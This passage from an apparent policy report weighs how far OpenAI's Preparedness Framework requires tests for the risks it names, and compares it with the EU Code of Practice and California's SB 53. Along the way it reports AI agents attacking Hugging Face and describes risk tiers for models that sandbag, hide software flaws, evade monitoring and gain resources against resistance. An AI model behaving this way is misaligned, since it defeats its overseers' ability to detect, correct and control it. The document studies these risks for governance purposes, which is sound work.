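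They also find that the framework *encourages* OpenAI to deploy models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm. Under an earlier version, OpenAI released its o1 model after rating it Medium for biological and chemical risks and for persuasion. Version 2 drops the low and medium levels because, according to OpenAI, they had no operational role in its work.

The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts, find that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the competitor's. Coggins and colleagues take this clause as support for the view that companies will race to the bottom on safety without outside regulation. They conclude from all their findings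 that the framework doesn't guarantee any practice for mitigating risk.

### Whether a voluntary document can demand anything

Coggins and colleagues classify none of the framework's evaluations as demanded, because the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file" and the CEO can bypass the evaluations.

If a PDF can't demand anything, as the first reason claims, a developer that promised to test every model for all 24 kinds of risk would score zero, the same as one that promised nothing. Every company would get that score whatever its framework said, so the score couldn't be used to assess the wording. Laws are only texts too, and they bind people because courts and officials act on them.

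The coding is also inconsistent on this point. In their table for the advisory group, Coggins and colleagues say that the framework *refuses* the group any power to block Leadership. The model treats refusals and demands as equally strong, so if the framework can refuse the group a veto, it should also be able to demand an evaluation.

The best reply is that leadership can enforce the refusal against the group's members, because it chooses them and makes the final decision. If the CEO wants to ignore the testing rule, only the board can enforce it, and the board may choose not to. On this account, the zero results from how OpenAI distributes authority, and another company could do better, for instance by giving an independent committee a veto over any release that lacks test results.

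This reply supports the count of zero but narrows what it shows. An engineer who can't release a model until the results have gone to the advisory group faces something very close to a demand. Coggins and colleagues coded only three senior actors, so the finding should be that the framework demands no evaluation from the people at the top. That is still worth knowing, because they are the people most likely to face commercial pressure to skip a test.

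Their second reason also goes somewhat beyond the text. OpenAI says that Leadership can make decisions without the advisory group's participation, which permits Leadership to skip the group's review. OpenAI does not say that Leadership may skip the automated tests. In practice, a CEO who controls the budget, the appointments and the release could probably skip them, but an auditor should record an explicit power to waive a test separately from the ability to skip it without consequences.

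OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 gives some evidence of how a voluntary framework can affect a company's actions. Under its framework, OpenAI is to halt further development of a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity until it has specified adequate safeguards. After deciding that Astra might be such a model, OpenAI paused some work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks, kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, and suspended many projects involving Astra or cyber research until they met a tougher security standard.

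Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development for safety reasons, and notes that the framework had committed it to a pause, so the text may have had an effect. But pausing "aspects" of development is less than the halt that the framework describes. The attack on Hugging Face a month earlier had also given OpenAI other reasons to slow down, although the company denied that its new safeguards were a direct reaction. *Request* seems the right code for a rule that a company follows to its own disadvantage while deciding for itself how far to go.

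Enforcement of a framework can also change while its wording stays the same. California can now fine a large developer for breaking its published framework. Coggins and colleagues (2025) say they did not analyse the regulatory environment. Even a fine does not make a rule a demand in the strict sense, because a company could break the rule and pay. It is therefore better to record the strength of the wording and the means of enforcement in separate columns.

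### Twenty-four risks as the yardstick

Coggins and colleagues say that OpenAI requests evaluation of "a small minority" of AI risks. Their list of risks includes environmental harm, AI welfare and unequal performance across groups. OpenAI doesn't claim to address these in its Preparedness Framework, which it limits to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The finding is therefore about the framework's scope and doesn't show that OpenAI names a risk without requiring a test for it.

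It also doesn't show that OpenAI leaves the other risks untested. Coggins and colleagues point out that the company evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models for hallucinations, fairness, deception and several other problems that the framework doesn't prioritise. OpenAI may still thoroughly test a risk coded *allows evaluation*, but it could stop without breaking the framework.

There is still a good argument for the longer list. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets all five of its criteria, which are that the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools of 2021) and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Coggins and colleagues object that a capability can enable severe harm without being measurable, new or instantaneous. A developer that writes its own criteria can leave out a serious risk, and comparison with an outside list will reveal the omission.

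The measurability criterion also makes a coverage audit harder. OpenAI calls a risk measurable if it can construct or adopt evaluations of the relevant capability, so every Tracked Category should have a possible test by definition. An auditor who looks only at the Tracked Categories will therefore find few gaps, because the risks without required tests are mostly in the Research Categories.

### How far the coding depends on the coder

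Coggins and colleagues report no measure of agreement between coders. They don't say how many people coded the framework, whether the coders worked independently, or how they settled disagreements. This matters because other coders could easily have reached different decisions in several cases.

One is governance failure, the repository's term for regulation and oversight that can't keep pace with AI. The coding rests on OpenAI's remark that rapid self-improvement could make its "current oversight practices" insufficient. But OpenAI requires an evaluation of the model's ability to do AI research, not of anyone's governance. Another coder might well leave this subdomain out, which would reduce the count from three to two.

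Coding competitive dynamics as *requests some research* is harder to defend. The code rests on the clause about competitors' releases, which calls for OpenAI to confirm certain facts before it lowers its safeguards. It does not call for research into competition between developers.

Under dangerous capabilities, Coggins and colleagues say OpenAI requests evaluation only of self-improvement. But the definition of this category they quote from the repository also includes weapons development and cyber offence, and OpenAI tests for both. They may have left these out to avoid counting them twice, though they counted self-improvement twice.

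None of these changes would affect the finding that OpenAI prioritises few of the 24 subdomains, but the claim about Medium capabilities is less secure. OpenAI requires extra safeguards only at the High threshold and above, which looks more like *allow* than *encourage*. Coggins and colleagues could answer that removing the label also removed a warning that might have made the company hesitate. That is a reasonable inference about the effect of the change, but a coder who kept to the wording wouldn't make it.

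In their favour, they call the work a proof of concept, and for each of the three actors they print OpenAI's words beside the code they assigned, so anyone who disagrees can see exactly where. The 24 subdomains are documented less fully, and only four have explanatory notes.

### Where the autonomy risks belong

Autonomy is easy to misclassify because OpenAI used to track all of it and now tracks only part of it. Coggins and colleagues treat the risk of a model going "rogue" as a research subject that is not systematically evaluated. The classification matters because OpenAI promises to measure tracked risks, but not research areas, at every covered deployment.

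The framework mostly supports their coding. In its note on the changes in version 2, OpenAI explains that it split the former Model Autonomy category into three. It now tracks AI self-improvement, while long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication and adaptation, are Research Categories because their threat models are not mature enough. An auditor who recorded autonomy as tracked would therefore be right only about self-improvement.

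Two other commentators read the change in the same way. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates the Research Categories from the three main ones. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi accepts the move for nuclear and radiological risks but objects to it for long-range autonomy and autonomous replication, arguing that both abilities were developing too quickly for OpenAI to call the threats immature. The objection looks stronger since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, and the agents' attack was at least close to that.

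Still, "research only" slightly understates what OpenAI wrote, because the framework does provide a way for autonomy to be tested. If a model reaches High or Critical in a Tracked Category, the listed response for long-range autonomy is to require a report on safeguards against a misaligned model. One way to argue in that report that the model is safe is to present an evaluation showing that it can't act autonomously for long enough to cause the harm.

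However, OpenAI isn't required to take that route. It could instead argue that the model follows instructions reliably, or that human oversight would catch any harmful action. OpenAI also labels the whole column of responses "Potential response". The auditor should therefore record long-range autonomy as a named risk with a firm commitment to research and an evaluation that is possible but not required. OpenAI lists even less for autonomous replication, where the only response is to convert it to a Tracked Category.

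### The version in force

As far as the public record shows, all of these passages still stood in late November 2026. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, but two weeks later *Path to Astra* still linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version when it gave Astra its rating. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company was still using the High and Critical levels on 5 November. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November include a revised Model Spec (the company's rules for model behaviour) but no new Preparedness Framework.

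OpenAI could still replace the file without announcing it, so an auditor should check the date on its first page, which is 15 April 2025 for version 2. The passages most likely to change in a new version are the instructions for Critical models, under which OpenAI must halt development in all three Tracked Categories until it has specified safeguards.

However, OpenAI has changed its position on autonomy in another document, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. There, OpenAI says that models in scope "undergo a suite of scalable evaluations" before deployment to indicate whether they have reached a new risk tier. The tiers for loss of control describe autonomy and deception directly. A model reaches the second tier if it matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, for example by hiding software flaws that survive expert review. It reaches the third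 if it can avoid monitoring while carrying out detailed plans and can gain resources against active resistance.

This is firm wording for abilities that the older framework leaves to research, although OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. If Coggins and colleagues coded both documents together, the subdomain on AI pursuing its own goals would probably move from research to evaluation. Harmful manipulation would be harder to code. The sentence about testing applies to models in general, but OpenAI has published no manipulation tiers to test a model against, and says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk. An auditor should record no required evaluation specific to manipulation.

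## Matching the two lists and calculating the mismatch

Once both lists are complete, the auditor joins them in a crosswalk, a table that shows which required evaluation, if any, corresponds to each named risk. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has eight headings for risks. OpenAI promises to test the three Tracked Categories and to study the five Research Categories. Depending on what the auditor matches and counts, the share of risks with a required test can be anything from 8% to 100%.

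### Building the crosswalk

Each row needs the risk in the developer's own words, the sentence that requires an evaluation (or a note that there isn't one), the type of match, and a reason for choosing that type. The main types are:

- *Exact*: the developer requires a test of the risk as it names it.
- *Partial*: the required test measures only part of the risk, or a stand-in for it.
- *One-to-many*: one test serves several risks, or one risk has several tests.
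- *Missing*: the developer requires no test of the risk.

A one-to-many match still needs a note on whether each link is exact or partial. For OpenAI's framework, a shortened crosswalk looks like this:

| Named risk | Required evaluation | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Automated tests before each covered deployment | Exact | The tests indicate whether a model has reached OpenAI's own cyber thresholds |
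| AI self-improvement | Automated tests before each covered deployment | Exact | As above, for the self-improvement thresholds |
| Biological and chemical | Automated biological tests before each covered deployment | One-to-many: exact for biological, partial for chemical | Biological results stand in for chemical ones |
| Nuclear and radiological | None | Missing | OpenAI tests refusals, which are a safeguard |
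| Long-range autonomy | None | Missing | OpenAI can argue that a model is safe without testing its autonomy |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | None | Missing | The only listed response is to make it a Tracked Category |
| Sandbagging | None | Missing | The listed response corrects the results of other tests |
| Undermining safeguards | None | Missing | The listed response assumes that someone has already found the behaviour |

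The last two rows are easy to get wrong. If a model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging), OpenAI plans either to draw out its real ability or to assume a cautious upper limit on what it can do. This would make the other tests more reliable, but it doesn't require anyone to check for sandbagging. For undermining safeguards, OpenAI says its case for a highly capable model's safety must hold up against the "discovered" ability or tendency, but it doesn't say anyone has to look for one.

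The auditor should count risks rather than tests. OpenAI describes evaluations that cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from ideation to release, and others that check whether a model can use tools, for instance to order precursor materials online. These evaluations all provide evidence about one risk. If each counted separately, a developer could raise its score by adding more detailed biology tests while leaving other risks untested.

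Auditors who want a finer scale can label each match exact, close, broad, narrow or related, which are the match types in SKOS, a web standard for organising vocabularies. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) use these labels to link 70 risks listed by Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, to 18 outside frameworks. One of the risks, that a system produces worse outcomes for protected groups, has ten links to eight frameworks, of which nine are close, one is broad and none is exact. They avoid "exact" partly because some of the entries they link to are activities, such as carrying out an impact assessment, rather than harms.

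A risk and an evaluation are also different kinds of things, so an "exact" match in a coverage crosswalk can only mean that the developer intended the test to assess the named risk, not that the test measures it well.

One of the ten links also shows why each label should come with a reason. Galdon Clavell and colleagues label the EU AI Act's ban on social scoring a close match for the risk to protected groups. But just before this, they warn that the ban is "a distinct and narrower anchor" than the Act's general duty on bias, which suggests that "narrow" was the better label. A sentence of explanation would show whether their choice was a slip or a considered judgement.

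Their working rule, "named gaps over weak matches", suits a coverage audit well. Under it, the nuclear row stays marked as missing, even though OpenAI's refusal tests at least concern weapons.

### Matching through an outside list

The crosswalk above uses only OpenAI's own terms, so it shows only whether OpenAI requires a test for each risk it names. An auditor can instead match the required tests to a reference taxonomy, an outside list of risks. This shows how much of the wider range of AI risks the tests cover, and it lets auditors compare developers that use different terms.

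Inconsistent vocabulary makes the two lists hard to compare. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) observe in *The AI Risk Repository* that "privacy" can mean either that a model doesn't leak its training data or that people are free from government surveillance. People also give one risk several names. The term "loss of control" causes the same trouble in safety frameworks.

The auditor should start from the outside list and work towards the framework, because a table built from the developer's tests has no row for a risk that the developer never considered. Galdon Clavell and colleagues make this point about their own taxonomy. They first show which outside frameworks include each Eticas category, and then run what they call a completeness check, taking another body's full list and looking for each item in their own. They used NIST AI 600-1, a 2024 publication by the US National Institute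 of Standards and Technology that lists twelve risk areas for generative AI. Eticas directly covers seven of them, partially covers four and misses one, intellectual property.

Even in this short check, the score depends on how partial matches are counted. Eticas covers 58% of the areas if only direct matches count, 75% if partial matches count as half, and 92% if they count in full. The one gap, intellectual property, is also debatable. Eticas covers leaks of confidential and proprietary information, which another coder might have called a partial match. Galdon Clavell and colleagues recorded a gap because an audit of a system can't measure copyright and patent questions.

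Eticas resolved that doubt against itself, which is to its credit, but its own auditors made the mappings. They chose a list organised like Eticas's, by what can go wrong, which made the comparison fairer but also made matches easier to find. China's TC260 framework sorts risks by origin, and Eticas could match it only by broad category. Safety frameworks mostly name harms and dangerous capabilities, so an auditor of them has the same reason to prefer a list of harms.

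### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The list that Coggins and colleagues used for OpenAI's framework was the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks that others had already named. Slattery and colleagues built it from documents that propose a general classification of AI risks. They found 17,288 records by running a search in April 2024, following up references and consulting experts. They screened 7,945 of these, using software that learned from their decisions and showed them the most likely candidates first. They read 91 in full and kept 43. By December 2025, they had added 31 more from later recommendations, bringing the total to 74 documents containing 1,725 risks.

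Slattery and colleagues then tried to sort the collected risks into a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models, which had six areas. When risks didn't fit, they revised the headings and tried again. They made changes to accommodate subjects including AI system safety, security vulnerabilities, and competition between developers. The resulting taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains, and they could place 87% of the 1,725 entries in it. The rest lacked detail or didn't meet their definition of a risk.

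In the table below, the last column gives the number of subdomains in which Coggins and colleagues found that OpenAI requests some evaluation.

| Domain | Subdomains | With some evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 0 of 3 |
| Privacy and security | Compromise of privacy; security vulnerabilities in AI systems | 0 of 2 |
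| Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem | 0 of 2 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 1 of 3 |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency | 0 of 2 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Centralised power; inequality and poorer jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | 1 of 6 |
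| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks | 1 of 6 |

The repository also classifies risks by cause, based on whether a human or an AI system brings them about, whether this is intentional, and whether it happens before or after deployment. This classification is less useful for matching because developers rarely organise their frameworks that way.

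The 24 subdomains are the best general list available, but they work badly as a denominator in several ways.

The subdomains overlap, so AI self-improvement alone accounts for two of OpenAI's three. When Slattery and colleagues sorted their own 1,725 entries, they assigned each to its single most relevant subdomain, although they accept that many risks span several. By that rule, self-improvement would go under dangerous capabilities, whose definition mentions AI development, and OpenAI's count would drop to two. Alexander Saeri co-wrote both studies, so even people who know the taxonomy well can apply it in different ways.

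The subdomains also differ greatly in size. The one for cyberattacks and weapons includes malware, lethal autonomous weapons, explosives, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI requires a test for some of these, so the whole subdomain counts as having "some evaluation", and the score doesn't reflect the lack of a required test for nuclear risks. Environmental harm is a separate subdomain with the same weight. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the repository doesn't capture how likely or severe each risk is.

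A score of 24 out of 24 is impossible if only model evaluations count, because some subdomains aren't risks that anyone could test a model for. Competitive dynamics and governance failure, for example, are conditions in an industry or a state. A developer could fund research into them but could hardly run a benchmark. Galdon Clavell and colleagues make a similar complaint about the repository's individual entries, which they say list causes, such as a lack of diversity among developers, beside harms, such as discriminatory outcomes.

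Slattery and colleagues report that even the documents behind the repository address only eight of the 24 subdomains on average, and the broadest addresses 20. Only 3% mention AI welfare. These documents only name risks, which is much easier than testing for them, so a developer with tests in three subdomains is less unusual than the fraction suggests.

### The measures

Four measures describe the mismatch. Let *N* be the set of risks the framework names, and *T* the set of risks it requires a test for. The vertical bars in the table mean "the number of items in".

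| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed but unassessed risks | *N* \ *T* | Risks in *N* that are not in *T* |
| Evaluations with no named risk | *T* \ *N* | Risks in *T* that are not in *N* |
| Coverage ratio | \|*N* ∩ *T*\| ÷ \|*N*\| | Share of named risks with a required test |
| Weighted coverage ratio | Σ*w*(*r*) ÷ \|*N*\| | Average weight *w* over every named risk *r*, from 0 for no commitment to 1 for a firm one |

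The set of claimed but unassessed risks is the most useful of these because it lists the risks by name. For Halden, the invented developer, it contains large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Someone worried about manipulation learns more from that list than from the coverage ratio of 50%, which would be the same if Halden had tested for manipulation instead of cyber offence.

The reverse difference is often empty, but it can expose a careless framework. Suppose Halden also promised to test every model for racial bias but didn't name bias among its risks. It would probably have set no threshold for bias either, so a bad result would have no consequence. OpenAI's framework may have one such case. OpenAI says it evaluates refusals of "high-risk queries related to building weapons". This could include conventional weapons, which the framework has no category for, but the phrase is too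 vague to tell.

A simple rule for weighting the ratio, based on the four levels of commitment strength, gives 1 to a firm promise to evaluate, ½ to a qualified promise such as "will test where feasible", and 0 to advisory or permissive wording. The ½ is arbitrary, since nobody knows how often a developer will decide that a test isn't feasible. An auditor should publish the unweighted ratio beside the weighted one and say what kind of wording receives each weight.

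### Calculating OpenAI's coverage

The April 2025 text supports at least seven figures:

| Calculation | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 Tracked Categories | 100% | Does OpenAI require tests for the risks it has decided to measure? |
| 3 of 8 headings | 37.5% | For what share of its own headings does it require a test? |
| 4 of 10 risks, after splitting combined headings | 40% | For what share of separate threats does it require a test, including tests by proxy? |
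| 3 of 10 risks, without the proxy | 30% | For what share of separate threats does it require a dedicated test? |
| (3 + 5 × ½) ÷ 8 | 69% | How much does it promise to do about its named risks, if research earns half credit? |
| 3 of 24 subdomains | 12.5% | In how much of the wider field of AI risk does it require some test? |
| 2 of 24 subdomains, with one subdomain per risk | 8% | The same, without double counting |

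The 100% figure isn't very informative, because measurability is one of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk. An auditor who left out the Research Categories would give OpenAI a better score for moving hard-to-measure risks to another table.

The 37.5% figure (3 of 8) is the best single one for a coverage audit because it keeps OpenAI's own headings and counts only tests. It depends on treating the Research Categories as named risks, which is reasonable because OpenAI says they have the potential to cause or contribute to severe harm. However, OpenAI adds that some of them pose no direct risk and matter only because they could weaken its safeguards. Sandbagging and undermining safeguards seem to fit that description, and excluding them would raise the ratio to 3 of 6, or 50%.

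Separating biological from chemical risk, and nuclear from radiological, brings the list to ten risks. Four of them count as tested only if biological tests can stand in for chemical ones. OpenAI justifies using biological tests for the whole category by saying that biological threats are potentially more severe. That is a reason to put biology first, but it isn't evidence that a biology test reveals skill in chemistry. If a proxy doesn't count, only biological risk, cybersecurity and self-improvement are tested, and the ratio is 30%.

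The auditor must split tested and untested headings by the same rule. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity can be met in two ways: automating whole operations against defended targets, or automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. An auditor who split these two, and split biological from chemical risks, but left the Research Categories whole would count 5 of 10 headings as tested, or 50%, even though OpenAI had promised no additional tests. Galdon Clavell and colleagues split a risk if assessing it would take two different methods and merge risks that an auditor would always test together, a rule that at least doesn't depend on which result the auditor prefers.

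The 69% is the figure most open to abuse, because it looks like a coverage ratio weighted by commitment strength but also counts promises of research, which is a different activity from evaluation. Under this formula, a developer that named eight risks, promised research into all of them and tested for none would score 50%, which is higher than OpenAI's unweighted ratio. If the weights apply only to promises to evaluate, as they should, OpenAI's weighted ratio is 37.5% again. An auditor can still report the 69% as a rough measure of how much effort of any kind OpenAI has promised, but not as coverage.

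The 12.5% and the 8% have a different denominator, so they describe the framework's scope rather than its coverage. A critic who cites them has to argue separately that the framework should include tests for risks such as fraud.

All seven figures are based on the April 2025 text. If OpenAI revised it to make just one Research Category a Tracked Category, the main ratio would rise from 37.5% to 50%.

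### Comparing shares of attention

Every measure so far treats a risk as either in a set or outside it. A framework might instead test every risk it names but devote nearly all its effort to one. Education researchers face a similar problem when they compare what a curriculum emphasises with what an exam tests, and a common tool for it is Porter's alignment index:

Alignment = 1 − ½ Σ|*x* − *y*|

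For each topic, *x* is its share of the attention in one document and *y* is its share in the other. The auditor adds up the absolute differences between *x* and *y*, halves the total and subtracts the result from 1. Identical distributions score 1, and distributions with nothing in common score 0. The auditor halves the total because one topic can gain share only if others lose it, so the sum counts each mismatch twice.

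Suppose a framework divides its discussion equally among four risks, while its required tests are split 60%, 30%, 10% and 0% among the same risks. The differences between the shares are 0.35, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25, which add up to 0.80. Half of that is 0.40, and subtracting it from 1 gives an index of 0.60. That looks like moderately good alignment, although one of the four risks has no required test.

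A second framework with the same four claims might divide its tests 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. Its differences add up to 0.90, so its index is 0.55. That is lower than the score of the framework that leaves one risk out, but a coverage audit should score the second framework higher because it tests every risk it names.

The index therefore cannot replace the list of missing tests, but it adds information once that list is empty. The auditor also has to decide whether to measure attention by sentences, pages, tests or money, and each could give a different result. If the auditor avoids this decision by dividing attention equally, the index adds no information. For OpenAI, the index is 0.375 when its eight headings get equal shares of attention and its three Tracked Categories get equal shares of testing, which is the same as the coverage ratio.

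### Checking which conclusions survive

The auditor should recalculate a conclusion with different headings, weights and taxonomies before publishing it. Comparisons between developers are especially sensitive to these choices. The table compares OpenAI with Halden, which requires tests for two of its four risks and promises research on a third.

| Method | Halden | OpenAI | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
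| Own headings | 50% | 37.5% | Halden |
| Combined headings split, proxy counted | 50% | 40% | Halden |
| Own headings, research counted as half | 62.5% | 69% | OpenAI |
| 24 subdomains, one per risk | 4% | 8% | OpenAI |

Halden scores higher when only tests count. OpenAI scores higher once research counts for more than a third as much as a test, because five of OpenAI's eight headings are research, compared with one of Halden's four. OpenAI also scores higher on the outside list, where Halden's two tests fall into the same subdomain. A claim that Halden has better coverage would therefore depend on the auditor's choice of method. It is safer to say that Halden requires tests for a larger share of its headings but has fewer headings.

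The weaker claim that OpenAI requires tests for no more than half of the risks it names holds under more ways of counting. It is true whether an auditor counts the eight headings, the ten separate risks with or without the proxy, or the six that remain without sandbagging and undermining safeguards. It depends on counting research as no more than a fifth of a test and on treating the Research Categories as named risks. An auditor can defend both choices, but should state them next to the claim.

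The finding that OpenAI requires tests in only a minority of the repository's subdomains is more robust. Even if the three subdomains that Coggins and colleagues code as research counted as much as tests, OpenAI would reach 6 of 24, or 25%. Removing the double counting would lower that figure.

OpenAI's framework doesn't require a test for nuclear capability, and changing the headings or weights can't add that requirement. But the 24-subdomain count doesn't show this gap, because OpenAI's cyber and biological tests are enough to mark the whole weapons subdomain as partly evaluated. An auditor who uses a reference taxonomy should therefore also keep the crosswalk in the developer's own terms, and publish both versions.

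## What the EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53 add

OpenAI can name nuclear risk in its Preparedness Framework without promising to test for it, because OpenAI decides what the framework includes. Two public texts now limit that freedom for the largest developers. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets a minimum list of risks and requires an evaluation of each. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a framework and follow it, but mostly lets the developer choose the evaluations.

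### The four risks in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their risks, and report serious incidents (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026).

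The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with these duties. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure advanced models. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that companies that sign and comply are presumed to conform with the Act, and that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

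The final text, available as Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists four "specified systemic risks":

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear*: enabling attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons much easier to acquire.
- *Loss of control*: people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- *Cyber offence*: enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
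- *Harmful manipulation*: enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

Signatories must identify all four for every model in scope, and must then analyse each identified risk in five ways. They gather general information about it, evaluate the model, work out how the harm could happen, estimate its probability and severity, and monitor the model after release. Naming a risk therefore triggers an evaluation in every case, although the text leaves some of the detail open:

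| Specified risk | Does naming it trigger an evaluation? | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Yes | Whether each of the four kinds of weapon needs its own test |
| Loss of control | Yes | Which possible causes to test, such as deception or self-replication |
| Cyber offence | Yes | Which kinds of attack to test |
| Harmful manipulation | Yes | How to measure an effect on large populations |

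Signatories "will conduct at least state-of-the-art model evaluations", and must finish the full assessment before they put a model on the market. The evaluations must include open-ended testing for behaviour that nobody predicted. The chapter defines "appropriate", a word that weakens many company promises, as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A company can still argue about what is suitable, but it can't use the word to justify doing nothing.

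### What changes for OpenAI

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework suggests monitoring for harmful manipulation after release but requires no specific test for it. The Code requires both, so OpenAI, as a signatory, can't substitute monitoring for testing. An auditor should still record the missing test requirement in the framework, but should also note that OpenAI accepted a duty to test by signing the Code.

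The Code also requires measurable risk tiers for each of the four specified risks, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. A signatory may use other criteria only for risks outside the four. OpenAI has published no tiers for manipulation, but it may still comply. Companies must send their full framework to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises model providers, but need only publish a summary. OpenAI may therefore have defined tiers that the public can't see.

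It is less clear whether the Code requires companies to test for nuclear risk, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. The Code's examples of evaluation methods include "proxy evaluations for classified materials", so its drafters evidently expected companies to test for such risks indirectly. But the duty to evaluate applies to CBRN as a whole, and a company could claim that its biological tests are enough. The better reading is that they aren't, since the chapter says signatories should interpret it in light of its aim, and a biology test shows little about whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

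### Identifying other risks

The four specified risks are a minimum, and signatories must also list other risks that could be systemic, drawing on five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter's examples include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage, concentration of power, and non-consensual intimate images.

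The company then decides which of these risks are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. Secondary considerations include how quickly the harm could occur and how hard it would be to reverse. Once the company identifies a risk as systemic, it has the same duty to evaluate that risk as it has for the four the Code specifies.

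A company therefore has discretion in identifying risks, but it must test for any it identifies. For example, a developer might conclude that discriminatory output isn't specific to advanced models, because much older ones produce it too, and so would not have to evaluate it under the Code. The developer must describe its identification process to the AI Office in a report on the model. But it only has to publish a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

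Every systemic risk identified under the Code has a required evaluation, so the Code's coverage ratio is 100%. OpenAI also scores 100% on its three Tracked Categories, but the Code's score is more informative because the developer didn't choose the four main risks.

### Exceptions to the testing duty

The broadest exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one for a particular risk. It applies only if the company foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen. The new model must also score no higher on simple benchmarks of general ability and of the ability relevant to that risk, apart from minor increases that don't materially add to the risk. No other known difference can make the new model materially more dangerous.

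A model that qualifies doesn't need independent external evaluation for that risk. The chapter doesn't expressly waive the company's own evaluations, but it allows the company to reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate. A new flagship model would rarely qualify, because its general abilities would be higher.

The weak point is that the earlier model can be any model released before the Code's publication, provided the company knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. A model that nobody tested for manipulation could therefore become the safety standard for manipulation.

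A company may also go without external evaluators if it searches early and can't find qualified ones, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could apply often. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the organisations dedicated to safety evaluation employ only a few hundred people full-time to work on frontier AI.

Another gap is that the full assessment is due before release, so a company that keeps a powerful model for its own use might never have to complete one. During development, signatories need only run lighter evaluations, which don't have to meet the chapter's standards of rigour.

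### What SB 53 counts as a catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 covers internal use explicitly but is much less demanding about tests. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly describes it as a "very light-touch approach" centred on transparency, and as much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

The main duties fall on developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. As enacted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

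- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form, risks from lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

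The cyber clause in California's definition seems to exclude attacks that a criminal directs using the model as an assistant, however much damage they do. The Code would count them, because its definition of cyber offence includes making attacks easier for malicious people. California's definition covers manipulation only where a model defrauds people on an enormous scale without supervision.

### What a framework must describe in California

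A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* sets out ten subjects on which the company must describe its approach:

1. incorporating national and international standards and industry best practice;
2. defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
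3. applying mitigations based on the results;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations before it deploys a model or uses one extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
6. updating the framework;
7. securing unreleased model weights;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing itself so that it carries out these processes;
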